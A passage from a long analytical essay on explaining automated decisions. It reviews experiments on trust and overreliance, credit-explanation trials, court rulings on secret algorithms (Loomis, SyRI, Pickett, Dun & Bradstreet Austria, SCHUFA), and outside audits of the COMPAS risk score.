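These results are compatible with the experiments on explanation, which made a different comparison. Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether further openness helped when participants already knew that an algorithm was involved, whereas Schilke and Reimann measured the trust lost by revealing AI use in the first place. A lender that discloses automation and explains the refusal in the same letter could therefore lose some trust and regain some, and neither set of experiments measures the net effect. The loss might also be smaller for a lender than for a professor,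 because students may feel that a professor owes them personal attention, while few loan applicants expect a banker to read their file with care.

The University of Arizona also reports that trust falls further if other people expose the AI use later. An organisation is therefore better off disclosing if it expects exposure, but has a reason to stay silent if it expects to keep the secret. This supports a legal duty to disclose, although a duty would not prevent the loss of trust that disclosure causes. People may also be right to lower their trust. If the professor's software grades badly, the students who trusted it less after the disclosure have become better informed.

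### Trust and warranted reliance

Reliance on a system is warranted if people follow it when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise trust without improving reliance in this sense, and researchers who design an experiment carelessly can mistake higher trust for better reliance.

Suppose a bank's system recommends accepting or refusing each applicant, and it is right about 80 of every 100. A loan officer who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones follows 80% of both kinds. The officer makes 64 correct decisions by following good advice and 4 by rejecting bad advice, or 68 in total. Now an explanation persuades the officer to follow 90% of recommendations, still without telling them apart:

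0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 72 + 2 = 74

The officer is now six points more accurate but catches only 2 of the system's 20 errors, down from 4. An explanation that exposed some of the errors would improve accuracy much more. If the officer followed 90% of the good recommendations but only half of the bad ones, the total would be 72 + 10 = 82.

Experiments need to include cases in which the AI system gives bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the system was right, so a participant who always followed its advice would have scored perfectly. Accuracy could have improved because participants paid closer attention or because they simply deferred to the system.

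*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that deliberately included mistakes. In them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula. The formula used either two inputs or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-input formula were the best at anticipating its predictions, so they had understood it. Yet they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input formula, although participants would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's predictions.

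To test whether people noticed errors, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced this apartment far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula's weights corrected the price less than people who could not. The researchers suspected that seeing the formula distracted people from how odd the apartment was. In the last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

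This result limits the argument that interpretable models help people find errors. Rudin's team found errors in its data by reading its models, but its members were specialists with a reason to look, whereas the apartment study paid ordinary people a flat fee to make a series of quick estimates. Publishing the lender's formula might still help a consumer group find fault with it, even if most applicants and loan officers would notice nothing.

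Professional training does not seem to be enough either. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the causes of respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The clinicians then saw predictions from an ordinary model and from models with a built-in bias, and half of them also saw explanations.

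| Model | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

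The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, which could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a useful benefit. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. This result does not support regulators' reliance on doctors to catch a biased model by inspecting its explanations.

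Later evidence does not overturn it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review from 2026, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a visual explanation as well, but the gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The review rates only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, an experiment with 118 people, counterfactuals beat two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not experts and their answers came from questionnaires. Officials seem to face the same difficulty. *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020) reports that in an experiment on AI-supported government decisions, even experienced people missed some mistakes, and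 being able to trace a decision back was not enough to prevent errors.

### A test with credit decisions

The evidence closest to the refused applicant's situation comes from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders in the UK. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit decisions and asked them to imagine being the applicant. Participants knew that the algorithm could make errors and earned money for each decision they judged correctly.

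Two of the decisions were right and three were wrongful refusals. In one wrongful refusal, the lender's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In another, the algorithm had used only debt-collection accounts and left out everything in the applicant's favour, including an income of £180,000. In the third, it had not considered relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

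Each participant saw one of four explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. A second showed which inputs the algorithm used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. A third combined the first two, and the fullest also included the exact decision rule.

| | Data only | Inputs and their importance | Combined | Combined, with rule |
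|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the refusal based on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

All four groups were good at recognising correct decisions and false data. But the more participants knew about the algorithm's reasoning, the less often they challenged it when it was bad. The share who objected, averaged over the three wrongful refusals, fell from 73% with the data alone to 61% with the full rule, while participants' confidence rose.

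Belton and colleagues suggest that seeing a rule leads people to check whether the lender followed it and distracts them from asking whether it is a good rule. The lender's published formula could have the same effect. An applicant who redoes the sum and gets 560 has confirmed the lender's arithmetic, but may not go on to ask why a missed payment should take away 60 points.

Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so the results do not show that applicants would do better if lenders told them nothing. In two of the wrongful refusals, the "right" answer depended on the researchers' prediction that the applicant would repay. A participant who thought debt-collection accounts should outweigh a high salary counted as mistaken, though many lenders might agree with them. The result for the data error is less open to dispute, since anyone could compare the lender's data with the applicant's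 profile.

More than nine in ten participants in every group called the information important and helpful. Only 62% of those who saw the data alone thought it was sufficient, compared with 78% of those who also saw the rule. A regulator that chose the explanation more people found sufficient would choose the one that led to the most mistakes.

This larger experiment, with money at stake, supports the apartment study. It gives less support to Kizilcec's warning about excessive information, because the fullest explanation did not make people less confident or less satisfied. (Confidence in one's own ability to challenge a decision is not the same as trust in the system, so the two results can both be true.)

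### Explanations that expose a mistake

Explanations can improve reliance on AI if they make its errors easy to see. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) tested people on mazes where the AI's route sometimes wrongly crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell as the explanation made the error more obvious, and people who knew that the AI was wrong did not follow it. Only 31 people took part in the comparison between the plainest explanation and a less revealing one, but the idea fits the other results.

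People can compare an explanation involving a wall in a maze or a debt they never owed with a fact they already know. The heatmap was harder to check this way. A clinician had to work out that the model was looking at bone, infer that it was using age as a shortcut, and decide how much to discount its advice. An applicant who learns that a missed payment counted against them can check their bank statements, but one who receives a list of 250 weights has nothing to compare it with.

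It also matters whether people make their own judgment before they see the model. In one of the apartment experiments, participants made their own estimates first, and those who could see the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in an earlier experiment. A bank could ask its loan officers to form a view of each application before they see the score, though this would take time and remove part of the reason for buying the system.

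### Explanations and the decision to appeal

The organisation's interest and the affected person's conflict most when an explanation discourages appeals. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource press release, November 2026) reports the results on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one, and emotional trust was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

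The press release's headline is too strong. On a scale from 1 to 7, an average of 4.22 is barely above neutral, and people with an explanation still leaned towards appealing. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust, which is a more interesting finding. Like the Dutch participants, these participants may have responded largely to the courtesy of an explanation, which a court could offer whether or not its decision was sound.

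Whether a fall in appeals is good depends on who stops appealing. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and reverses every wrongful refusal that is appealed. With no explanation, half of the wrongly refused and half of the rightly refused appeal. A reassuring letter with no useful information lowers both rates to 40%. A specific letter that lets people recognise errors leads 80% of the wrongly refused and 20% of the others to appeal.

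| Letter | Appeals | Wrongful refusals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 500 | 50 |
| Reassuring | 400 | 40 |
| Specific | 260 | 80 |

The reassuring letter saves the lender 100 appeals but leaves ten more people with a refusal they did not deserve. The specific letter saves the lender even more work, corrects 30 more errors, and spares 270 rightly refused applicants a hopeless appeal. A lender that counted only appeals would consider both letters a success. The Dublin study's figures have the same limitation, because an average intention to appeal does not show whether the people who gave up were the ones with good grounds.

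Organisations may not look much further than whether an explanation calms people. The article *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them*, from the business school INSEAD, treats rejected customers' frustration as a problem the company can solve with an explanation that appeases them. But appeals also serve the affected person. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes an appeal's value in correcting errors from its value in respecting the dignity of the person who brings it. If an explanation dissuades someone from a justified appeal, the error goes uncorrected, even if the person feels respected.

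Imagined cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. Someone who imagines losing in court knows only what the scenario contains, while a real litigant knows which facts the court got wrong and might be angrier after reading an explanation that repeats those errors. A real appeal also takes time and often money, so many people who say they would appeal never do. An explanation could therefore change what people do by more or less than it changes what they say they would do.

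The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of how researchers and institutions evaluate AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK affected the people whose cases went through them. Lenders are in a better position to fill the gap because they send large numbers of refusals. A lender could randomly assign different explanations to real applicants, then have a reviewer check a sample of refusals in each group, including those that nobody appealed. This would show which explanations made wrongly refused applicants more or less likely to appeal.

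## Court cases: how judges weigh secrecy against explanation

These cases normally involve one person who received a bad result and an organisation that says its method is secret. The judge must decide how much of the method that person may see. Courts' decisions have ranged from requiring a printed warning to granting access to the source code.

### Rulings from the United States and the Netherlands

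In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score whose method was secret, but required a warning about its limits. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence from a judge who had seen a report from COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, that rated him a high risk. The developer, Northpointe, kept the score's weights secret, and Loomis argued that this prevented him from checking whether the judge had relied on accurate information. The court replied that he could check the inputs, which came from his criminal record and his own answers to questions. It ruled that the score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the method was secret, that the scores relied on data about groups, and that some studies had questioned how COMPAS classified minority offenders.

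Checking the inputs can reveal a conviction that belongs to somebody else, but it can't show whether the model gives a factor too much weight. The warning also gives judges no guidance on how far to discount the score. In the hospital experiment, even explanations of a biased model did little to restore clinicians' accuracy, so a general caution seems unlikely to help judges much.

A federal court in Texas treated secrecy as a more serious problem in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The district rated teachers with software from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores, and teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. SAS kept the equations and code secret even from the district. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis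 of every teacher, which might change everyone else's scores.

The court found that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. It did not order SAS to disclose anything. It said that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

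The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records from different public bodies to pick out people whom officials might investigate for fraud. The government withheld the risk model and its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour to avoid detection, and the law did not require it to tell people that the system had flagged them. The authorities used SyRI only in districts they considered problem areas, so the residents of those districts bore the risk of error. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not given the court enough information to verify its account of how SyRI worked, so the court could not rule out discrimination. The government did not appeal.

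New Jersey's appeals court went furthest towards disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in Corey Pickett's murder case relied on TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Its developer, Cybergenetics, treated the source code as a trade secret and had offered only a tightly restricted inspection. The court held that Pickett needed the code to challenge the program's reliability. It gave the defence the code and records of testing and known bugs, under a protective order limiting how the defence could use them. The court noted that independent reviewers had found problems in other DNA programs by reading their code.

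The code was worth having in that case because people had written TrueAllele's method into it. A defence expert would learn much less from the code of a machine-learning model.

Discrimination law offers another route to disclosure. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in May 2025 that job applicants aged 40 or over could join a claim that Workday's hiring software screened out older people. Claimants who get this far can ask for the other side's documents, usually under a confidentiality order, though the ruling itself did not give anyone access to the software. This route does not help applicants who only want to know why an employer rejected them and have no evidence of discrimination.

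### A refused phone contract

European law offers such an applicant more. The leading judgment is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the case. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in the proceedings as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough.

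The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it owed her nothing beyond what it had already sent. It lost in October 2019, and the ruling became final. The company still sent nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough, so she took the case back to court.

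The information she had received did not match the refusal. The company had sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". But the refusal was based on a profile that rated her a bad risk for payments of €10 a month. Similarly, if the invented lender refused an applicant for scoring 560 and then explained a score of 700, the explanation might be correct about the 700 but would not help the applicant contest the refusal.

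The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what CK needed. Applied to the invented lender, the expert's list looks like this:

| What the expert wanted CK to receive | In the lender's case |
|---|---|
| The personal data that the company had processed | Six years of history and one missed payment |
| The formula behind the score | 500 + 20 × years − 60 × missed payments |
| The value she received for each factor | +120 and −60 |
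| The ranges within which different data receive the same value | Whether six years and eleven months still counts as six |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | A year of other applicants' scores |

With the first four items, the applicant could redo the calculation. The expert added the last item so that CK could check whether the others were true. If someone else with six years of history and one missed payment had scored 620, the applicant would know that the lender had left something out. But disclosing the full list would in effect give the formula to anyone who asks, along with data about people who have no part in the dispute. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether EU law required that much disclosure.

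### What counts as an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If it allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

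Scholars had long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation, because it mentions an explanation of the decision only in its preamble. The Court of Justice settled the question by considering why people are entitled to information about a decision. It held that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it, so they have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result.

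Paragraphs 58 to 62 of the judgment set out what that explanation must contain. It must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form (58). Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough (59). The organisation should find simple ways to convey its criteria, but need not disclose the whole algorithm (60). The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used, and a system's complexity does not excuse a failure to explain it (61). For a credit profile, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result (62).

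The lender with the 250-input model would therefore fail, even though it published all the model's code. The lender with the short formula is in a better position, because the Court objected to complex formulas and applicants can follow this one, especially if the lender works through the calculation for them.

The statement described in paragraph 62 is a counterfactual explanation, much like the lender's letter, but I doubt the letter is enough by itself. Paragraph 61 requires that applicants learn which of their data played a part. The letter mentions only account history and the missed payment, so it would not meet this requirement if the model also used 248 other inputs. The lender could add a list of inputs, but even that could start a dispute about trade secrets.

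The words "actually applied" also matter when choosing an explanation method. The Court does not discuss particular methods, but a lender that relied on an unfaithful attribution, like the one that wrongly gave an applicant's district as the reason for the decision, would seem to break the law as well as mislead the applicant.

Under the judgment, if the company had prepared a separate profile for the phone operator, CK could demand access to it. The company also had to explain how it had reached that result and why it contradicted the score it had sent her.

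However, CK did not get everything she needed to check the explanation. The Vienna court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if its recipient can tell whether it is accurate. The Court of Justice confirmed that people can verify the data an organisation holds about them, but did not entitle them to the formula or to other people's scores. Without these, CK could not test the company's account of its method, so someone else would have to.

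The right also does not entitle applicants to a justification, at least as the Court describes it. An applicant can find out that a missed payment lowered their score by 60 points, but the judgment does not require the lender to justify that number. Górski's complaint about merely formal compliance therefore still applies.

### Confidential review as a balancing procedure

Explaining a decision to one person may harm someone else if it reveals trade secrets or other people's data. In paragraphs 67 to 76, the Court of Justice says that data protection is not an absolute right and that courts must weigh it against other rights in proportion to what is at stake. Access should not harm other people's rights, including trade secrets and the copyright in software. But under the GDPR's preamble, these considerations must not lead an organisation to refuse all information.

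If an organisation believes an explanation would reveal protected information, it must hand that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The Court adapted this procedure from a ruling on personal data as evidence in civil proceedings, where a national court can look at the data first and then release all or part of it to the other side.

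As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow this, because the competing interests must be balanced case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

The ruling takes the final decision about secrecy away from the party that benefits from it, as Cofone and Strandburg recommend. An organisation can still be allowed to keep its secrets. The lender, for example, might persuade the reviewer that its weights are valuable and easy to copy, and that a counterfactual with a list of inputs would be enough for the applicant, but it would have to show the reviewer the weights first. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case partly because it had not given the judges enough information to check its claims.

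Confidential review under the GDPR guarantees less access to secret material than the protective order in *Pickett*. Pickett's own experts could read the code, and they had good reason to look for faults. In a case like CK's, an official or a judge sees the secret material, but the judgment does not require that the applicant or their lawyer see it too. EU law guarantees more access in lawsuits about stolen trade secrets, where a court can restrict who sees the documents but must admit at least one person from each side as well as their lawyers.

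An official reviewer also needs skill and time. The Vienna court had to appoint an expert just to say what CK should receive, and Larsson and colleagues doubt that public authorities will have enough staff for this kind of work. With those resources, a reviewer could run the applicant's data through the real model and compare the result with the letter, which no applicant can do.

Reviewers may not check whether the organisation's explanation is accurate. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court should do so, but the answer covered only the balancing of rights and interests. The duty to submit material also applies only when the organisation claims that the material needs protection. A lender that claimed no secret and sent out plausible but false letters would not have to submit anything. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need, but somebody has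 to give them a reason to look. In CK's case the score visibly contradicted the refusal, but applicants whose false explanation agreed with the refusal would probably not complain.

### The German judgments on SCHUFA

For years, people in Germany who were refused credit struggled to find anyone who owed them an explanation. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (Hubrig, 2026) describes how banks referred them to the credit bureau SCHUFA, while SCHUFA said that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice closed this gap in December 2023 in case C-634/21. According to a summary by the law firm Loschelder (2023), if banks give a credit score a decisive role in lending, producing the score is itself an automated decision, which the GDPR in principle forbids. In such cases SCHUFA therefore owes the explanation, even though the bank sends the refusal.

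Applicants then had to prove that the score had been decisive, although only the bank knew how it had reached its decision. The OLG Nürnberg (2025), a higher regional court, placed the whole burden of proof on the applicant. It did not expect the credit bureau to help, because the bureau has no more insight into the bank's decisions than the applicant does. When a claimant tried to stop a bureau's automated scoring, the OLG München (2025) also required specific evidence that a business had relied exclusively or mainly on the score.

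Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, decided four cases on these questions on 21 October 2026. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the written reasons. In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with a table of the scores it had sent to businesses over the previous twelve months. For each score, the table gave the probability that the claimant would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications or length of credit history.

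The ratings amounted to a coarse feature attribution. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that this did not satisfy the claimants, who wanted to know about the method behind the scores. The higher regional court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimants more, and SCHUFA appealed.

SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of a score only if the score was decisive for a decision with serious consequences, such as the refusal of a contract. It sent the cases back to the Dresden court, which must now examine whether that was so.

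But the judges also made this much easier to prove. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026), consumers at first need to show only that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that an unfavourable decision followed soon afterwards. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. Rijo reports that the judges named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

The presumption will sometimes be wrong, but those mistakes do little harm. Suppose banks refuse 100 people shortly after receiving their scores, 70 because of the score and 30 for another reason, such as low income. If applicants have to prove what happened inside the bank, most of the 70 will never get an explanation. Under the presumption, all 100 can ask for one, and at worst SCHUFA will explain 30 scores that made no difference. That is some extra work for SCHUFA, whereas someone who cannot get an explanation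 may never discover an error that also harms their next application. The Nuremberg court was right that a credit bureau does not know how the bank decided, but the bank is the bureau's customer, so the bureau can ask more easily than the applicant can.

Where the right exists, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. The 2023 letters were not enough. To satisfy the court, a company that lists its ratings must also explain how they combine. This seems to require more than the counterfactual explanation that the Court of Justice thought a national court might accept.

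SCHUFA also cannot refuse by saying in general terms that its method is a business secret. This is a considerable change from 2014, before the GDPR applied, when the Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA keep its formula secret, including the weights and the groups it compared people with.

The Dresden court will have to decide how detailed the explanation must be, and the claimants have to reword two requests that were too vague. For now, SCHUFA doesn't have to tell them anything more, according to mobiFlip's *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (2026). A more detailed explanation would reveal more of the secret formula. A rival would learn little from a statement that past defaults count for much more than the length of someone's credit history. But if SCHUFA had to state the exact points for each type of data, volunteers who pooled their letters might be able to rebuild a good part of the formula.

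The judges also questioned whether the right covers SCHUFA's "base score", which the company calculates only for consumers themselves. Their doubt is understandable, because a score that no business receives cannot have decided a contract. But SCHUFA shows this score to people who want to know how creditworthy they are. CK's case shows that a score given to a consumer can mislead, since hers looked excellent although the profile behind the refusal was less favourable.

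### SCHUFA's victory and its critics

Press reports of the German judgments disagreed about who had won. The headline of *SCHUFA-Urteil* said that the court had decided in favour of the data collectors, while Rijo's said that SCHUFA had lost its blanket defence of trade secrecy. According to Hubrig, SCHUFA celebrated the end of the consumer-friendly Dresden rulings in a press release. The outcome did benefit SCHUFA, which no longer has to explain its weights to people who ask only out of curiosity.

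Hubrig welcomes the presumption but considers the rest of the outcome dangerous, because people can now find out how the system works only after they have lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that a right meant to give them control over their data has become a way to limit the damage afterwards. Others paid little attention to the judgments because the cases concerned old letters. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score with twelve published criteria, and a new provision on scoring entered German law on 20 November 2026. Hubrig replies that the judges were interpreting the GDPR, so their interpretation will still apply after the old score is gone.

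The wording of the GDPR gives Hubrig some support. It requires organisations to provide information about a system's logic "at least in those cases" where they make automated decisions with serious effects, so the duty could extend to other cases. But the Court of Justice described the main purpose of the information as helping people to contest a decision, and this purpose does not apply to someone who has not been refused anything.

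The restriction harms people who plan ahead. If the invented lender's applicant wants to apply for a mortgage in two years, an explanation today would give them time to correct a false record or build up a longer history. Under the German judgments, they might have to apply and be turned down before getting one.

One argument for the restriction is that it hinders the kind of bulk copying seen in the attack experiments. But SCHUFA could ration explanations less crudely by giving each person one explanation a year of the score it holds on them, whether or not a business had refused them. Bulk copying would still be difficult, and people could find errors before the errors did any damage.

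### Disputes that never reach a judge

Court cases are a poor guide to how often secret systems make mistakes, because people sue only if they know a system was involved, suspect an error and are willing to spend years pursuing it. Those whom SyRI flagged might never have known it was involved. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, yet more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which then sent the case back to Vienna. In another Austrian case, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), someone first asked for their data in April 2021, and the Supreme Administrative Court annulled the lower court's ruling about five years later.

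Good explanations can increase the number of lawsuits. Suppose one lender wrongly refuses 1,000 people and tells them nothing, and one in 500 discovers the error and sues. Another lender wrongly refuses 100 people but sends them letters giving specific reasons, and one in 20 sues. The secretive lender faces two lawsuits and the more open one faces five, although the secretive lender made ten times as many mistakes.

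Winning a case also doesn't prove that the system was wrong. Pickett won the right to examine TrueAllele without a finding that the program was faulty, and Loomis lost without anyone establishing whether the score was accurate. The Houston case settled, so no trial tested the teachers' scores. A ruling doesn't guarantee an explanation either; CK, for example, got nothing further from the company after October 2019.

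Judges have to weigh the risks that disclosure will help people game a system or expose trade secrets, without measuring either risk. The court in The Hague did not determine how many people would have evaded SyRI if they had known its indicators, and no judge in these cases estimated how much research a developer would abandon if it had to explain its scores. The rulings establish who must justify secrecy, and to whom, but provide little evidence of how often the justification would turn out to be true.

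A dispute between one person and one company is also badly suited to finding patterns. CK could challenge the profile that kept her from getting a phone contract, but her case could not show whether the company's scores were less accurate for women, or for people at certain addresses. The expert's list of a year's scores might have given her a start, but somebody would have to compare many people's results to find out.

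## Outside audits: what can be checked without access to the system

An audit compares a system's results for many people, so it can find problems that none of them would notice alone. Katyal describes a 2018 complaint that Facebook let employers aim job advertisements only at men. Women with grounds to complain were hard to identify, because a woman who had not seen an advertisement did not know she had missed it. Auditors of a secret system usually have to judge it by its results, which they may not be able to get.

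### Performance in place of explanation

Some philosophers of medicine argue that good results are enough, even without an explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still cannot fully explain how lithium works. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they relied on a theory of how the disease returned that trials eventually refuted. Doctors' reasoning is opaque too. When a doctor adjusts a treatment for an unusual patient, nobody can inspect the experience behind that judgement, and the reason the doctor gives afterwards may not be the real one.

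On this view, regulators should treat an AI system like a drug and approve it for the specific uses in which tests have shown that it works. Some authors go further and call the preference for readable but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues, who quote the phrase, defend interpretability by arguing that patients benefit only if doctors interpret a system's output well. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

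A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the effect of asthma and correct it. Defenders of opaque models reply that the network was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed care. That is fair, but an ordinary accuracy test on past patients would have scored the network well without revealing this problem. Defending a model by its performance therefore requires testing it on the task for which the hospital will use it.

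An outside audit also needs someone other than the seller to run the test. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* lists the lack of independent guarantees of performance and fairness among the problems with secret risk scores in criminal justice.

### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS rates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime, on a scale from 1 to 10. ProPublica (2016), an American news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its reporters never saw the formula. These are their figures for 6,150 black and white defendants, counting a score of 5 or more as risky:

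| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated risky, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated risky | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the score biased because of the second row. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the score was fair because of the last row: a risky rating meant roughly the same thing for both groups. Both sets of figures are correct, and simple algebra connects them. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of people rated risky who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders rated risky is

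p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

For black defendants, this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45, and for white defendants, 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23. If p differs between groups, an imperfect score cannot make the other three rates equal across the groups. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal of the US federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

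ProPublica and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* disagree partly about which rates ought to match, and outcome data cannot settle that question.

Outcome data did show that the secret formula added little accuracy. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College predicted reoffending in the same county using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. Their rule was right 66.8% of the time and COMPAS 65.4%. All these studies counted arrests, which miss undetected crimes and partly reflect where the police look, but that weakness affects both predictions. If a public rule with two inputs does as well, the developer can hardly claim that secrecy protects a more accurate product.

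### Errors that secrecy hid

ProPublica had also used a statistical test to separate the effect of race from that of age, sex and criminal history. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found a probable flaw in that test. The developer had published an outline of its formula, without the weights, in which each extra year of age lowers the score by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with little or no criminal history, would form a straight line when plotted against age. The researchers found instead that each year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from there to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

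ProPublica's test assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the COMPAS score. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a mistake about age could look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted a curved age effect from the score, knowing a defendant's race barely helped to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced one method's typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history, but they call this a hypothesis because only the developer can check it.

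The developer's side replied that the published formula was only an informal description. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* objects that the formula is an equation, and asks whether practitioners and reporters might also take it literally. An outsider still cannot tell whether the documentation was wrong or just imprecise.

Secrecy also hides mistakes about individuals. Rudin and colleagues found people with long or serious criminal records and the lowest possible score, including a man whose record included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery. Somebody may have entered the data wrongly, or answers missing from the public data may have lowered the score. The researchers warn that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost every 137-item COMPAS questionnaire. That overstates the danger to the scores, since each score uses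 26 answers and two ages, according to their table. Even so, with an independent 1% chance of error in each input, about a quarter of defendants would have at least one wrong.

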